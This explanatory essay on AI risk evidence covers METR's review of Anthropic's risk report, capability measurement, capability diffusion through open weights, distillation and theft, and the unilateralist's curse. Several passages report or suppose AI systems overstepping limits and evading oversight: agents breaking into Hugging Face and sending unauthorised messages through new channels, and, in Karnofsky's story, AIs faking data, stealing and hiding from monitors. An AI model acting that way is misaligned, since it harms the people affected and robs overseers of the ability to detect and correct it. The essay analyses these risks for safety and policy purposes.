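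### What METR thought of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has published unusually detailed arguments about the risk from its own models, so readers can see how far current tests can support such arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) described the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

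Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and that safeguards would probably prevent less general misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger.

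In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

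The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't run its own tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. A model that can't do much damage is safe whatever its motives, so a developer can rely on that argument without solving the problems of hidden behaviour. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and a developer needs to know when it no longer holds.

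### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check.

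Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. This is probably partly because capabilities are improving so quickly. A 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days, so having enough people try enough of these tasks is slow and expensive. If the trend continued for another year, testers would need tasks that take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Earlier in 2026, Cotra had predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure AI agents through the end of the year.

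Other tasks are hard to score, whatever their length, because they depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers therefore can't yet expect AI to take over designing tests.

The time-horizon measure is less precise than its popularity suggests, as one of its main creators warned in METR's January note on its limitations. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time may therefore hide large changes in the pace of progress.

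Tests can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long in the estimates as in OpenAI's real work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Real work is messier, so the tests may still be right about what models could do under good conditions. Developers might worry too early if they rely on such estimates, or too late if they rely on everyday work.

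METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was automating Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the ai.rud.is summary, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were *saturated*, meaning that models score so highly that the tests can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one.

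In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard, clearly verifiable claims about risk. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures, but that this isn't very reassuring if nobody knows whether the procedures work.

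### How developers could stumble into catastrophe

Karnofsky illustrates these problems with a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. In it, early AI systems give customers false information or offensive answers. Companies train them to do this much less often. Some people conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe, since companies can't sell a product that insults its users.

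Later systems do more serious things. AIs that do research fake their data, and others that have to make money break into bank accounts. Companies again train them not to, and the incidents again become rarer. But the AIs have learned to avoid being caught. They steal only when people are unlikely to find out, or wait until they have enough power that getting caught wouldn't matter.

Two characters, A and B, argue about whether AIs are becoming safer. A has a chart on which dangerous incidents become rarer as AIs get more powerful, and expects a big enough model to have almost none. B replies that the AIs may just be getting cleverer and more patient, and points out that researchers spent a week on one theft and could not explain it. When A asks for evidence, B says the company should require evidence that the risk is low before it continues. A replies that other companies would go ahead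 anyway.

A isn't a fool or a villain. A has real data and has acted on every problem that anyone found. The mistake is to treat the number of *discovered* incidents as the number of incidents. Several kinds of evidence could help to separate real progress from better concealment:

| | If models are becoming safer | If models are getting better at hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that routine monitoring finds | Fewer | Fewer |
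| Incidents that a surprise audit finds with much more effort | Fewer | Little change |
| Behaviour when a model believes nobody will check | Improves | Stays bad or gets worse |

A's chart covers only the top row. Research by Kutasov and colleagues gives a small example of why the other rows matter. Training Claude models on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits.

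A developer can also measure how good its auditors are by planting flaws for them to find. Suppose one team secretly trains 20 flaws into copies of a model and another team finds 15 of them, or 75%. If the auditors then find 6 flaws in the real model, it probably has about 8, with 2 still hidden. But flaws nobody planted may be harder to find. Anthropic uses some related evidence from training processes it designed to be adversarial. On that evidence alone, it concludes only that unnoticed severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

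The story isn't a forecast, since Karnofsky assumes a world that makes little preparation, and he accepts that misalignment may turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue". Events in 2026 have also differed from the story so far. The incidents became more serious instead of disappearing from view, companies disclosed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work. The harder test will come if incidents become rare after the new training and monitoring, because A's chart will then look most convincing.

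### What developers can learn from small failures

Developers can release a model to a few users, fix the faults that appear and then let more people in, so they don't have to find every fault before release. Most software companies work this way, and it helps with AI too. METR would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if people hadn't already been using it for weeks without a major incident. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says there is "some truth" in the broader idea that safety will improve as people use AI for more important things, because they will then be willing to pay for safety.

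The value of finding faults through a system's first users depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in a million requests. If the first users make 3 million requests, there is a 95% chance that they will see at least one failure, and they will see three on average. If each failure costs $200, the developer learns about the fault for about $600, which is a small price. But if a single failure could start an epidemic, the developer would learn about the fault only after the epidemic had started.

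Staged release works well for faults that are fairly common and easy to notice and fix, such as invented facts, broken code and needless refusals. It can also warn of a worse failure if a smaller one has the same cause. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and it led OpenAI to change how it trains and monitors its models.

But a developer has to draw the right lesson. OpenAI's first response to its agents' unauthorised messages, for example, didn't stop them from finding another way to communicate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later gave up that position. If a company blames only the set-up when the model is also flawed,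 it will fix the set-up but leave the flaw in the model.

Developers can learn little about other harms until it is too late. Someone who uses a model to design a weapon will try to hide it, and a slow loss of human control may never produce a reportable incident. A model in limited release also has fewer opportunities than it would if it ran much of the economy, so its behavior may not show how it would act with that much power (the King Lear problem again). Staged release also can't prevent harm that a model does before its release, as happened at Hugging Face.

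Learning from failures also takes time. In Karnofsky's story, people diagnose each incident only after companies have greatly improved the AI behind it. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks that the newest models can handle would double while a developer spent 3.6 months investigating an incident.

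## How dangerous capabilities reach less careful hands

Even if a developer trains a model carefully, tests it well and keeps it away from criminals, other people may have the same capability a few months later. Some of them will be careless and a few will be malicious. How much one developer's caution helps depends largely on the length of that delay, because afterwards a criminal can use someone else's model.

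### Five ways a capability spreads

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that identifies what is in a photograph with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

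Developers also publish their methods, so others don't have to rediscover them. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also published a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, The Decoder reported. Leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas still spread when employees change jobs, and separate teams can discover the same thing. Sharing research can slow a race, as it does in Gan's model, but it also helps people outside the race.

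A developer that releases open weights gives away the finished model, so nobody else has to train it. It also gives up control for good. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. People who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

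Another route is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. At $25 per million tokens, a company could buy 500,000 answers of about 2,000 tokens each for $25,000. The stronger model's developer may have spent millions of dollars teaching it to do the work shown in those answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking tests. That would make sense if those models' safeguards blocked most answers about hacking, leaving few to train Kimi K3 on.

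Theft can remove the delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may break into a company and steal a model's parameters. The thieves might get a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release, without the filters that run on the company's servers. If RAND is right that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable states, even very careful companies can't rule out such theft.

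Even if a careful developer guards its weights and looks for customers who seem to be copying its model, it can't stop chips from getting cheaper or other researchers from having the same idea.

### How costs fall while the leaders move ahead

Let *C*₀ be what it costs to train a model with some capability when that capability first appears, and let *h* be the number of months in which the cost halves. After *t* months the cost is

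*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the cost of a capability halves every eight months, one that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million after two years, about $3 million after forty months, and less than $1 million after about four and a half years.

A halving time of eight months is, if anything, slow by past standards. According to figures Pilz and colleagues collected, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halved the cost of image recognition about every six and a half months. For language models, they cite GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a halving time of about seven months.

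Those figures stop in 2022, and estimates for today's models are rougher. Moonshot says Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power. If that improvement took a year, better methods are still halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability about every nine months. Progress may also have sped up in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, though bigger training runs could explain part of that change.

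The formula covers only the computing power for training. A group with $3 million would also need data and engineers who know how to train a large model, which is difficult even for people who can afford the chips.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that each developer, including the leaders, gets more performance for the same money. The table shows both effects for three developers with fixed budgets, assuming the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Each figure is what the developer's model would have cost to train at the start.

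| Training budget | At the start | After two years | After forty months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $800 million | $3.2 billion |
| $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $3.1 million | $3.1 million | $25 million | $100 million |

The middle developer takes two years to reach the level where the leader began. By then the leader, even on a fixed budget, is training models that would once have cost $800 million. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors were doubling their training spending about every two years, which would raise that figure to $1.6 billion. The newsletter Interconnects calls the result "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

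The leading developers are likely to discover new dangers first, and they may be able to use their better models to defend everyone else. For example, a company could use its newest model to find the flaws in a web browser before criminals find them with an older one.

Having a better model than an attacker gives less protection when a capability has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so having the best one is no longer much of an advantage. Some dangerous knowledge may be similar, because once a model can explain how to make a particular poison, a criminal has little use for a better explanation. Defence may also be harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

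The falling amount of computing power needed for training can't fully explain how quickly capabilities spread now. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's general index of capability, and GPT-5 scores 150. If better methods halve the computing power needed every nine months, an elevenfold reduction should take 32 months, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative, so the true difference may be smaller. Moonshot may also have had unusually efficient methods or learned from other companies' work, or perhaps the index makes K2.5 look better than it is.

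### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far behind each open-weight model was at release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

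Other estimates range from about three months to ten, partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Without updates, a model falls another day behind each day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had gone from 64 days behind to 93 by December 3. Averaging over a longer period smooths this out. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

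The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can tune its model for public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions may end up in its training data. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. By Raschka's method, however, R1 was 130 days behind, further than Meta's Llama 3.1 had been the year before.

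Older tests can make a trailing developer look as if it has caught up. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024 on the tests of that period. But that same month, OpenAI announced o3, a model built for harder problems.

For misuse, the lag on a dangerous skill matters more than the lag on a general index. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short tasks, such as finding one flaw in a program, and the seven-month figure came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates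 the lag for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that testers can use. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the delay between the first model with a dangerous skill and the first downloadable one is probably longer than estimated. That extra time helps defenders only if somebody tells them about the danger or lets them use the unreleased model.

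Once criminals have a capable open-weight model, using it may cost them very little. On tasks both models could reliably solve, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost 28 cents per task.

### Moonshot's attempt to release a less dangerous model

Moonshot's recent releases show that a developer can take steps against misuse while still giving its models away. Before it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the British and American governments' testing institutes evaluated the model's hacking skills. TechInformed reported that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to exploit software flaws or attack networks. Moonshot released the weights anyway. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which was perhaps a reason to accept the risk.

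For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
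| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts roughly doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which was three months old. Moonshot then published the weights of a model that solved more than twice as many of the tasks as K3.

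The cuts probably had a limited effect because hacking has a lot in common with ordinary programming. AISI thinks that hacking skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. K3.1 Pro is very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. To remove much more of the hacking skill, a developer might have to make its model worse at the work customers pay for.

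People who download the weights can also train the model further on hacking examples. It is unclear how much of the lost skill this would restore, but the extra training should cost far less than training a new model.

Moonshot met its stated aim, because by its own count DeepSeek's open-weight model was already better at hacking. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, criminals could have used DeepSeek's model instead. The argument is sensible for one release, but it ties a company's standard to what the least careful competitor has already done, as does OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards.

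### What Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it wouldn't release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

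The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview almost immediately, releasing GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. OpenAI can't have developed GPT-5.5 from scratch in 16 days, so it must have been working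 towards the same level independently, and nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have prevented that.

GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor and block its users. Criminals needed a model they could run without supervision. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

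At least one such release came sooner. On September 17, a little over five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which it considered the best open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks by itself. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and gains from looking safer, but the government's assessment supports its view that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking.

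The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of roughly five months over people using open-weight models. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser and needed only one click from the victim.

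### Restricting access or preparing for its spread

Some people want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public for as long as possible. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). He argued that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

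Restrictions only work for long if they cover every capable developer, and governments haven't managed that. Washington considered banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but so far it reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Limits on chips are also hard to enforce. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that it wasn't allowed to have.

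Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that most attempts to contain a capability would fail because of falling costs. She proposed preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes how people could avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For example, a bank could respond to AI-assisted fraud by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, delaying unusual transfers and refunding victims.

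How long the lag needs to be depends on how quickly people can act. Suppose a company that makes hospital software needs two weeks to confirm a flaw and six weeks to write and test a fix, and a hospital installs updates every three months. The hospital could be exposed for five months. A head start like the one Mythos Preview gave would protect it just in time. If the head start were only 64 days, the fix would be about a week old when it ended, and the hospital might not have installed it yet. Installing updates every week would help this hospital more than adding another month to the lag.

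Toner's proposal doesn't rule out temporary restrictions like Anthropic's, since they are one way to create a buffer. There is a sharper disagreement with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues for relying mainly on resilience. They think trying to control who has powerful models would require increasingly intrusive rules and leave society dependent on a few suppliers whose failure could hurt everyone. They would rather put defences where the harm happens. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote it.

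This argument is strong for harms like fraud and hacking, where defenders can keep adjusting and survive some failures, but weaker for biological weapons. People can't update their immune systems as they do software, and a few months is very little time to build vaccine factories or improve ventilation in public buildings. If a capability greatly favours attackers, a short lag may not help much, and restricting access may be the only measure that works quickly. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict them in advance.

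### How wider access can help defenders and limit concentrated power

Defenders also need capable models, and may need ones that no company can filter or withdraw. During the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. According to AISI, open weights also let an organisation run a model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its needs and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights.

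By restricting the release, Anthropic put the people it didn't choose at a disadvantage. A small company whose software was just as vulnerable as Apple's had to wait for access. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June and opened applications for three levels of access in October, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

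Governments can cut off access to closed models. In 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital or foreign government that depended on those models would have had no say in the decision. Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, which protects its users from losing access but worries people who fear misuse.

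Mozilla sees a parallel with the early web, when one company tried to control how people reached it. As examples of what open models allow, it cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones without a signal. Small models like these add very little to the danger of cyberattacks or bioweapons, so a government could leave them alone while restricting the few most dangerous models.

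Open weights reduce the power of leading companies less than they might seem to. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included a full description of the training data, so outsiders can run and modify the models but can't recreate them. Gains in training efficiency also improve the models of developers with the most compute, so people who depend on free models will usually be some months behind whoever can afford the largest training runs.

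## How small risks and separate decisions add up across many developers

A developer may decide that a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe is worth taking because its AI could cure diseases. That decision might be defensible if only one developer made it. But as capabilities spread, more developers make the same decision, and the public bears their combined risk.

Suppose *n* developers each run a risk *p* in a given year, and the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that at least one of them fails is

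1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, it comes out like this:

| Developers | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |

Ten developers would each have to cut their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to about 1 in 10,000 to bring the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years down to 1%. A developer's own experience would give it little reason to do this, because even with a 1% yearly risk, it has a 90% chance of getting through the decade without causing a catastrophe.

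When developers' risks differ, the riskiest developer contributes most to the combined risk. If nine developers each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has 5%, the combined risk is 5.9%. If the nine eliminated their risk, it would still be 5%. If the tenth instead reduced its risk to 0.1%, the combined risk would fall to 1%.

### When the risks are not independent

Frontier developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train their models in similar ways, so they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of a failure each year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 9.6%, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 8,800. If the developers instead share a method with a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance each year of making all their systems fail together, both chances are 1%. Shared methods are therefore safer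 if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, and much more dangerous if people could cope with one failure but not with several.

Faults can also pass from one company's models to another's, even when the companies share no code. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users posted their conversations with it online, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

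Uncertainty about whether shared safety methods work also changes the total risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the usual methods work, giving each developer a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that they don't, giving each a yearly risk of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe from ten developers in ten years is about 19%, rather than the 63% it would be if each had an independent 1% risk every year. Three years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the methods don't work from 10% to less than 1%. But that is reassuring only if the systems stay much the same, and AI systems keep changing.

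In other ways, assuming independence makes the total look too low. One developer's failure can cause another's, for instance if its agents break into a rival's computers. More competitors can also lead everyone to take fewer precautions. If going from five developers to ten raises each one's yearly risk from 1% to 1.5%, the total rises from 4.9% to 14%. The formula helps explain why individual risks have to be so small, but its result shouldn't be treated as a forecast when the inputs are guesses.

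### The unilateralist's curse

The number of developers matters even when nothing malfunctions. Several well-meaning parties may each be able to take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or a model's weights. If each decides separately, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

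They compare it to an auction in which nobody knows exactly what the item is worth. The highest bidder has probably overestimated its value, and that overestimate tends to grow with the number of bidders.

In their model, a step has a true value to the world, *V*, which may be negative. Each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and a party goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased. This is how often somebody goes ahead with a harmful step:

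| Parties | *V* = −1 | *V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The right-hand column shows that the curse is weaker when a step is clearly terrible. Its strength depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors in judging the step. Those errors are probably large for frontier AI, since informed people disagree about whether some releases are useful or disastrous.

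The spread of wild rabbits in Australia is a real example of one person's decision causing harm that other people's restraint could not prevent. In the middle of the nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm and would provide "a touch of home". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

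The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development would benefit the world by one unit and needs the consent of ten companies that judge it with the same errors as before. Even if all ten care only about the common good, the chance that they all agree is 18%.

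*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same name for a dilemma in which companies A and B race because each fears the other will be less careful. The original curse can occur without rivalry.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which works well if they disagree because they know different things. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information that someone is considering publishing.

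A party can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should ask how good the step is likely to be if everyone else has judged it harmful. If good and bad steps are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors do, the best rule for four parties is to act only when the estimate is above 1. This rule cuts the chance that somebody takes a step of value −1 from 50% to 9%, and leaves a 94% chance that somebody takes a step of value +1.

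*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse is a problem of naive judgment and doesn't apply to altruists in general. In its example, 15 people can each write a risky paper, and each person's impression of whether it would do good is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions and the paper is harmful, someone will write it 99% of the time. Rational people who couldn't talk to each other would write it only about 15% of the time when their impression was favourable. That lowers the chance of a harmful paper being written to about 43%, which is still bad. A majority vote would lower it to under 2%.

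The post cites some evidence that real people make this kind of correction. Individual jurors in an experiment took account of when their vote would matter, and firms bidding for oil fields in US federal auctions seemed to allow for the winner's curse. But those firms had practice at bidding, which few AI companies are likely to have.

The remaining remedy is to defer to a group, a law or an institution when deciding what to do, while keeping one's own opinion. The choice of rule makes a big difference, as this table for five parties shows:

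| Rule | A step of value −1 happens | A step of value +1 happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well here because everyone in the model is equally competent and public-spirited. Deciding who gets a vote is harder in practice. A vote among frontier AI companies would leave out nearly everyone who would suffer from a mistake. It would also leave out anyone who had given up building frontier AI because it seemed too dangerous, which would make a vote to go ahead more likely.

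### When deference blocks good steps

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the main objection to deferring is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whom most contemporaries thought was wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that deferring would have required Galileo to give in to the Church, and calls this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". The draft also raises the concern that deference helps powerful groups coordinate. For example, society is better off if any member of a cartel of mafia bosses might walk out.

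*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that a general rule of deference would add another obstacle to progress, since people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from lawsuits to lost promotions. The post recommends arguing instead about the specific harm a given step would cause. This seems right for most inventions.

The objection is weakest for steps that are both hard to undo and very harmful if they go wrong. A bad scientific theory does limited damage before someone refutes it, whereas nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are released. Ellsberg's colleagues were also not neutral judges, since many had worked on the war. When people who disagree have different interests, the theoretical model's assumption that everyone wants the common good fails, and a lone dissenter may be the only one pursuing it. As a compromise,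 a commenter on the post suggested that people form their own judgments but act jointly.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) takes the worry about numbers to its extreme by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

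The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. The world is vulnerable because:

- Police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors.
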